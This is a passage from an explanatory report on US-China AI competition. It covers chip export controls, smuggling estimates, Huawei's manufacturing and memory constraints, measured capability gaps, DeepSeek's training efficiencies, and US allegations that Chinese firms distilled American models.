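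Companies asked to ship over 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026 (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). About 31% of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

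Few of these chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 each. This time the delay was mostly on the Chinese side. Stanciuc reported that chips piled up in Hong Kong while Beijing held back import approvals. In August the Chinese government let some in, but each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

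Congress may soon tighten the rules again. By 9 December 2026 the House had put three export-control bills into its final version of the annual defence bill, which neither chamber had yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Blackwell chips are already off limits in practice, so the act would mainly stop the administration from allowing sales later. The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act deals with smuggling.

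### Three figures for China's share

Epoch AI's three published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%, and they measure different things at different dates.

| China's share | What Epoch counts | Date | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Performance of known GPU clusters located in China | May 2025 | Not counted separately |
| About 10% | Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | October 2026 | Only where customs records show them |
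| Just over 5% | Compute that Chinese companies own | End of 2025 | Excluded |

Smuggling accounts for most of the difference between the lower two estimates. Just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents is about 1.1 million. Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100-equivalents, brings that to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the total. Given the range around the smuggling estimate, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 14%.

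The 10% figure comes from customs and production data, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It may include some smuggled chips, because selling them is legal in China and importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. It also counts chips by location, so it would include an American company's servers in Shanghai and exclude a Chinese company's servers in Singapore.

The 15% figure is the oldest and the hardest to interpret. Epoch AI took it from the same kind of cluster records that Pilz and colleagues used, which cover only 10–20% of world capacity. China's true share could be higher, since Chinese operators disclose little, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound. But the records also miss much American capacity. China's share has probably fallen since the estimate was made, because world compute has grown quickly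 while Nvidia's legal sales to China have almost stopped.

### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the first building started running in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100-equivalents, and two more buildings, which started in May and August 2026, brought the site to 81,000. Epoch expects 104,000 by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Its staff judge that a building is running from signs such as satellite images that show its cooling-tower fans turning.

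Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world by that measure.

| August 2026 | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | About 1.1 million |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,160 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | About $79,000 | About $33,000 |

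Colossus 2 has almost 14 times as much compute but cost less than six times as much. By these estimates, Huawei spends about 2.4 times as much money and electricity on each unit of compute. China can generate plenty of electricity, so the higher power use is a smaller problem than the cost and the shortage of chips.

Horinger is still large enough to train a capable model. At 40% of rated speed, and if all its buildings worked as one cluster, it could complete the earlier example's training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a little over four days. Colossus 2 would need about eight hours. The chip shortage does more to limit how many ideas an AI company's researchers can test and how many users the company can serve.

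### Why Huawei cannot simply make more chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's total reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. Other Chinese companies make AI chips too, but they compete with Huawei for some of the same scarce parts.

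High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest of these. A processor can work only as fast as data reaches it, so AI chips have stacks of memory beside the processor, joined to it by thousands of tiny wires. Two South Korean companies and an American one make nearly all the world's supply. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce the stacks in quantity.

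Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is in short supply. Epoch estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Huawei's 2026 output use it. Another 750,000 use a slower, more common type of memory, and the remaining 510,000 rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts.

Manufacturing is the next limit. The machines that print the finest circuits use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures most of Huawei's chips, can't buy them. It gets fine detail out of older machines by printing each layer in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese company TSMC will fit about 224 million into the same area of Nvidia's next generation of chips.

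Huawei can make up for low density with bigger processors, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. If D were 0.1, 51% of pieces of silicon measuring 6.65 square centimetres, about the size in Huawei's 2025 chip, would work. At 4 square centimetres, the size in its 2026 chip, 67% would work. Epoch thinks Huawei chose the smaller size for this reason. The resulting chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the rated speed of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

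Huawei used to avoid part of this problem by getting processors from TSMC. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC shipped over two million of them to Huawei shell companies after the controls began. TSMC stopped supplying the firm that had ordered them and reported the matter to the authorities.

Huawei's software limits how much developers can get from the chips it does make. Nvidia has improved CUDA, its programming system for AI chips, for almost two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

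Huawei's best answer so far is to link more chips together. Its current system joins 384 chips with fast connections, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and Huawei plans one with 8,192. This helps with some kinds of work, such as running a model that can be split across many chips. But distant chips communicate more slowly in such a large system, and Huawei has not published figures showing how much more slowly.

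More memory alone would not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei had used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, Nvidia would have made almost 200 times as much compute. Epoch attributes this to Nvidia having 73 times as much usable memory and getting 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch expects CXMT's growth to cut Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times, but faster Nvidia processors to raise its advantage in compute per gigabyte to 9 times. Nvidia would then still make about 100 times as much compute. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, but Nvidia will probably make five to eight times that amount in 2028.

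These comparisons use rated computing speed. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips move data in and out of memory, which often matters more for running a model than for training one. By that measure, Huawei's domestically supplied output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is more than a third of all the compute in China and about as much as xAI had at the time. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points.

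Epoch's first method starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s that suppliers allegedly diverted or that have gone missing. Epoch reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion has been detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100 equivalents.

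For the second calculation, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found perhaps 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling from a few hundred to many thousands of chips a year. With an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, the median estimate is about 700,000 chips. Epoch simulated both calculations and averaged the results, giving more weight to the first.

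The evidence is thin, although the two medians are close. Two cases account for about 90% of the known diversion. One concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that appears to have fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. When Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, the Megaspeed case rested on press reports. The Business Times reports that US prosecutors have since alleged in an indictment that the company helped divert chips to China, and that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

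As a separate check, Epoch AI found in trade records that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is only one route through one country, so a total of several hundred thousand is plausible.

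### Rented chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without bringing them into China, because the controls apply mainly to the movement of goods. A developer in Beijing can rent a cluster in Malaysia and receive only the results of the computation. This is generally legal unless the customer or the purpose is on a US prohibited list. Partly to limit such rentals, the Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have capped chip sales to most countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect.

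Nobody has published a reliable total for rented compute. The three shares above exclude it unless a Chinese company owns the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't enforce its own rules without this information and recommends requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. For a developer, rented chips are in some ways better than smuggled ones, because they can be the newest models and come with Nvidia's support. They are also easier to lose, since the United States could ban such rentals and the owner could then cut off access in a day.

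### The capability gap in months

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. To measure the gap, researchers usually take a Chinese model, find the first American model that did equally well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases.

In January 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines scores from many tests to compare Chinese models with the leading models. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in spring 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind.

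METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks take skilled people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in November 2025, that length was about 54 minutes on software tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about the same level eight months earlier, in February 2025. The margin of error is large, with METR's range for Kimi running from 25 to 100 minutes.

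The disagreement comes partly from the choice of tests. Developers know the public tests and can prepare for them, deliberately or not. The government's evaluation included non-public tests, which may be why its estimate was less favourable than DeepSeek's. Ratings by ordinary users tend to make the gap look smaller still. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model's lead on a popular voting site fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Voters mostly ask everyday questions, which several models can answer well, so their votes are a poor measure of performance on the hardest work.

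The measured gap also depends on when it is measured. If a new Chinese model matches an American one that is seven months old, and the next Chinese release comes four months later, the gap will reach 11 months just before that release, even though no developer has slowed down. Lee's estimate of six to 12 months for open-weight Chinese models covers much of this cycle. All of these methods also rely on release dates, and a company may finish a model months before releasing it.

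The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. The capacity of the largest site doubles about every seven months, so Colossus 2's lead over Horinger corresponds to a little over two years. Chinese developers also have chips outside Horinger, including Nvidia's, which partly explains why the gap in models is smaller. They can also save compute by copying published methods and learning from the outputs of American models, as DeepSeek has done.

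### Whether the controls caused the gap

Chinese companies' strong demand for the chips is the best evidence that the controls hold China back. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications would have nearly tripled China's stock of compute, and even the 879,000 the Commerce Department approved would have increased it by almost half. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

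After a briefing in April 2026, two House committee chairmen, Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage and that China was getting round them through smuggling, distillation and remote access (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). The briefing was classified, so outsiders can't judge the evidence the chairmen heard.

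American companies were already ahead when the export controls began in October 2022, and they have far more money. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. These firms could not have matched American spending on chips even if the United States had allowed every sale. The controls probably account for a good part of the hardware gap since 2023 and a smaller part of the gap in models. Nobody can measure either part exactly, because nobody can observe how Chinese firms would have done without the controls.

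Critics argue that the controls will help China in the long run by giving Huawei customers it would never have won from Nvidia. Epoch AI describes how this could happen. Chinese laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips switch to Huawei's and find faults in its software. Huawei fixes the faults, more laboratories switch, and Huawei uses their feedback to design its next chip.

There are signs that Chinese chips are displacing Nvidia's in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50%, from about 90% before the controls. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips were already running popular models and starting to train them. The delivery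 company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined in detail.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replies that selling American chips would not hold Huawei back. Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet demand, and the Chinese government can create demand for them whenever it wants by restricting imports. Beijing's refusal in 2026 to let in most of the H200s that Washington had approved supports the second point. China had also named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 national AI plan, five years before the controls on AI chips.

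Export controls on chips and those on chipmaking tools and memory have opposite effects on Huawei, though much of the debate treats them as a single policy. Limits on chip sales bring Huawei customers, while limits on tools and memory stop it from supplying them. For now the second effect is stronger. Whether that lasts depends heavily on the memory maker CXMT, which analysts expect to increase its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

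## DeepSeek and distillation

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, has built models close to the frontier with far less compute than its American rivals have. It has published much of the engineering behind these models. US security agencies allege that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies also trained their models on answers extracted from American ones. Officials and developers disagree about how much of China's progress this explains.

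### The DeepSeek-V3 training run

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager, founded DeepSeek in 2023. In December 2024 the company released a model called V3 and described its training in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. By the usual rule, pretraining took:

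6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Each chip therefore averaged roughly 340 trillion operations per second, about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers. Many large training runs do as well, so V3 was cheap mainly because its training needed few operations.

Meta's Llama 3.1, then the largest American open-weight model, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 11 times as much as V3. In DeepSeek's own tests of the two models after pretraining alone, V3 did better on most benchmarks.

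### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

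The company said that the total leaves out earlier research and the experiments it ran on designs and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $60 million. During post-training, V3 learned from worked solutions produced by a DeepSeek model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model either.

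Tech Buzz China estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of all the compute a developer spends on a model. At a fifth, the compute for V3 would have cost at least $28 million. At about a tenth, OpenAI's share in 2024, it would have cost $56 million. Both sums are modest for an AI company, but they are five to ten times the published figure.

Many people nevertheless compared $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American companies. Compared with the final training runs of other models, DeepSeek's was still cheaper, but by less. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and investors began to doubt that AI companies would need so many chips. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

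### How DeepSeek saved compute and memory

V3's largest saving came from its mixture-of-experts design. Most of the model's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that always runs. For each token, the layer scores all 256 and runs only the eight that score highest. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, training would have taken 18 times as many operations.

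Such models are difficult to train because a few experts tend to attract most of the tokens, overloading the chips that hold those experts while other chips sit idle. DeepSeek's engineers added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software slightly lowered this number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. Dividing a model into experts reduces arithmetic but not storage, since any expert may be needed for the next token. DeepSeek's smallest set-up for generating V3's answers for the public used 320 chips.

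The second saving came from arithmetic with fewer digits. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space and which the chips can in theory multiply twice as fast. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so if one number in a large group is far bigger than the rest, scaling the group to fit it rounds many of the small numbers to zero. DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups of, for example, 128, so that an outlier could distort only its own group. In trial runs on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

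DeepSeek also shrank the model's memory of the preceding text. To choose the next token, a language model uses numbers calculated from each earlier token, which it stores to avoid recalculating them. With the standard method, a model of V3's dimensions would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version of 576 numbers and reconstructs the rest when required. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 400. One H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Other developers also reduce this memory in their own ways, so the saving against a typical rival was smaller.

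Some of the work was a direct response to US export rules, which had forced Nvidia to slow the links between H800s. V3's experts were spread across many chips, and sending tokens between them took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that each chip calculated on one batch while it exchanged data for another, and they sent each token to at most four servers. To do this, they had to reserve 20 of the 132 processors on each chip for handling traffic.

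The engineers' skill therefore replaced a good many chips. But it becomes a weaker substitute over time, because DeepSeek published these methods and companies with more chips can use them too. A rival with ten times the compute keeps that advantage if it adopts the same design.

### V4 and its successors

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash, in April 2026, and V4.1-Flash in September. The figures below come from its technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), except those in the last column, which are calculated using the usual rule.

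| Model | Released | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | Up to 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

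DeepSeek's compute per model has grown slowly. V4-Pro, which came 16 months after V3, took about three times as much. The company found that V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro had about the same knowledge, reasoning and coding ability before post-training, although V4.1-Flash took less than half as much compute to train. DeepSeek attributes the improvement partly to better training data.

DeepSeek also continued to reduce its models' memory use. With a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 10% of the memory and 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes for each token of a long text, so a million tokens take up less than a gigabyte. These designs reduce the need for high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest part of a Chinese AI chip.

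V4 ranked near the top of the world's open-weight models but behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own tests put its reasoning ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and slightly behind GPT-5.4. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* rated it the best Chinese open model but judged it further behind the frontier than the three to six months DeepSeek estimated. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) expressed doubt that it even beat its main Chinese rivals.

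DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches closed frontier models on most benchmarks and can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. The 95% figure depends on which tasks the company counted. DeepSeek reports that the model equals the leading models on version 2.1 of the Terminal-Bench test but falls short of them on version 4.0, which requires expert knowledge of science. It also trails them at working with images.

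According to Gizchina (2026), DeepSeek acknowledged when it released V4 that a shortage of high-end chips was limiting how many requests V4-Pro could handle. Efficient design had let DeepSeek train the model, but serving it to many people still required chips the company didn't have.

### Training on Huawei chips

DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips trained V4. On the day of its release, Huawei announced that all its large Ascend systems could run the model, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. DeepSeek reports testing a technique for overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. It also quoted an unnamed senior Trump administration official who said that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips, which would have broken export rules. Reuters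 couldn't find out where the official got this information.

According to a leaked transcript from July 2026, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Tech Buzz China checked this ratio against the chips' specifications and found it reasonable for running models. For training, it estimated that one Nvidia chip does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips, which would make the allocation equal to no more than 2,000 Nvidia chips.

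Post-training suits Huawei's chips better than pretraining does. In reinforcement learning, a system spends most of its time generating answers, and many copies of the model can do that without waiting for each other. In pretraining, thousands of chips have to exchange updates at every step, and one faulty machine can stall the rest. Tech Buzz China concluded that 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but that nothing establishes that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei chips.

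In June 2026 a team led by Huawei said it had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of V4 on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, traced the claim to the Shenzhen government. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

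Raw speed is probably not the main obstacle. At 30% of rated speed, 16,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips could complete a training run of V4-Pro's size in about seven weeks, or two to four months after allowing for failures and restarts. LongCat, which Meituan says it trained on Chinese chips, took about 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as V4-Pro. Tech Buzz China judged Meituan's account of the run feasible and consistent. But LongCat performs only about as well as American companies' cheaper models, and Meituan has not disclosed how much time it lost to failures.

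DeepSeek seems to be preparing for a full training run on Huawei chips. Liang told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In September the two companies released free programming tools for Ascend chips, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek failed to complete an earlier training run on Huawei hardware, so V5 will be a good test of how much the chips and their software have improved.

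### How distillation works

A developer can also save compute by using someone else's model as a teacher. The developer collects questions, sends them to the stronger model and keeps the answers that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers token by token, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher's owner may have used enormous amounts of compute on reinforcement learning before the teacher could solve such problems, but the student's developer can get the solutions by paying only for the queries.

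Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne carried the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

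Developers distil their own models too. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then combined their abilities in one general model. The general model, as the student, writes an answer, and at each position a specialist assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by:

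KL = Σ q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

Here q(x) is the student's probability for token x and p(x) is the teacher's. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and is zero when the two distributions are identical. This gives the student much more information than a finished answer does, because it includes the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative. DeepSeek can use this method because it has the specialists' parameters, whereas a customer of a closed model normally receives only the text.

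The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also measured the effect of distillation between the company's own models. Training an earlier DeepSeek model on R1's solutions raised its score on a mathematics test from 74.6% to 83.2% and on a coding test from 31.1% to 37.4%. These are large gains from changing only the post-training data, but the model also wrote much longer answers to the mathematics problems, which take more compute to produce.

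### The US allegations

American complaints about DeepSeek go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made broader accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models. The agencies alleged that since late 2024 the six companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reported. They listed which models each company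 had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the activity.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers around the world use it. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, and hiding a company's identity to get around those terms is different from distilling its own model.

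When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators called it a standard method of AI development. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment, a US official told Reuters. China's embassy in Washington had earlier denied the accusations and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

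### How much distillation explains

The US agencies described distillation as "the core" of the six companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, had earlier said that theft by distillation was part of the reason.

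DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens from American models would be only 0.03% of the pretraining data. The same amount would matter a great deal in post-training. Developers fine-tune on millions of examples, and a million examples of 1,000 tokens each come to one billion tokens. Stolen answers could therefore have supplied much of the material for teaching a model to reason, write code and use tools, but very little of its general knowledge.

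Distillation also cannot account for the low cost of training V3. GPT-4's answers contain no information about how to balance experts across chips or train with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's engineers developed those methods.

It remains uncertain how good the models would be at difficult tasks without American outputs. Finding out would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with those outputs and one without, and nobody outside the companies has both. DeepSeek's disclosures about data don't settle the question. The company says it removes the outputs of weaker models from V4.1-Flash's pretraining text because they add little information, but this filter would not exclude answers from a stronger model.

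Distillation also keeps the student model dependent on its teacher. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that too much of it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that companies which rely on distillation may fall behind as American developers get better at detecting and blocking it. If Chinese models keep pace even as those defences improve, their developers' engineering and the training data they produce themselves probably matter more than American officials think.

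### Chinese state and citizen data

DeepSeek has disclosed nothing to suggest that it used government records or surveillance data to build its models. The company describes V3's training text as mostly English and Chinese, with extra mathematics and programming. For V4, it lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with an emphasis on scientific papers and technical reports.

DeepSeek gives more detail for V4.1-Flash, which also handles images. The training text includes recent code from open-source projects. DeepSeek found that its own web-crawling software had favoured pages of text, so it restarted the search for images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages run by an American non-profit. It trained the part of the model that processes images on about 47 billion pictures, each paired with a short description that the website's owner had already written.

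DeepSeek describes its training data in broad categories of its own choosing, so government data can't be ruled out. It mentions some specialised datasets, such as those for reading text in images, but doesn't name all their sources. State data would support the claim of a data advantage only if it had noticeably improved the models, however, and the improvements DeepSeek reports have other explanations, such as better filtering, more code and more reinforcement learning.

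V3's one clear strength in Chinese was on a test of factual questions, where it beat GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it trailed both on the English equivalent. This is what one would expect from a model trained on more Chinese text, much of which any developer can find on the web. This language advantage does not depend on state surveillance.

If the US allegations are correct, the data that Chinese developers went to most trouble to get came from American companies' models.

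### The spread of capability through open weights

DeepSeek lets anyone download the parameters of its main models. It released V4 under the MIT licence, which allows people to use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. A user who downloads it gets the result of the training without paying for it. If V4-Pro was trained as efficiently as V3, and at the same assumed GPU rental price, its pretraining alone would have cost about $16 million.

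Running the model is much cheaper, though a home computer still can't do it. V4-Pro stores most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers, so they take up roughly 800 gigabytes, and the model needs more than ten H100s. Two servers with eight chips each could serve a small group of users and would rent for about $40 an hour at $2.50 per chip, which a university or medium-sized company can afford. Serving millions of people takes far more chips, so the large cloud companies keep much of their advantage even when the model is free.

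Adapting a model can be cheaper still. V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental rate. Someone with a similar budget and good examples could retrain an open model for medicine or law. People can also use the same methods to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and DeepSeek cannot recall copies already downloaded. Monitoring large clusters may help governments find out who is training a frontier model, but it gives them little control over what people do with the model after its release.

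Open weights also make distillation easier. Anyone who runs an open model can read the probabilities it assigns to every token, and so can use the fuller method that DeepSeek used on its own specialist models.

American companies benefit too. Hsiao (2026) found in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. These developers don't have to train a large model of their own, but they rely on someone else to produce the next one. ChinaTalk noted that other Chinese laboratories had been moving away from open release before V4, so the supply of new open models depends on a small number of companies that can afford the training and are still willing to release the models openly.

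## Where AI researchers are trained and where they work

About half of the authors at the world's largest AI conference earned their first degree in China. Chinese institutions now employ slightly more of the conference's authors than American institutions do, whereas in 2019 American institutions employed five times as many as Chinese ones. American companies still build the best models, but many of the people who work on them came from China.

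### How to count researchers

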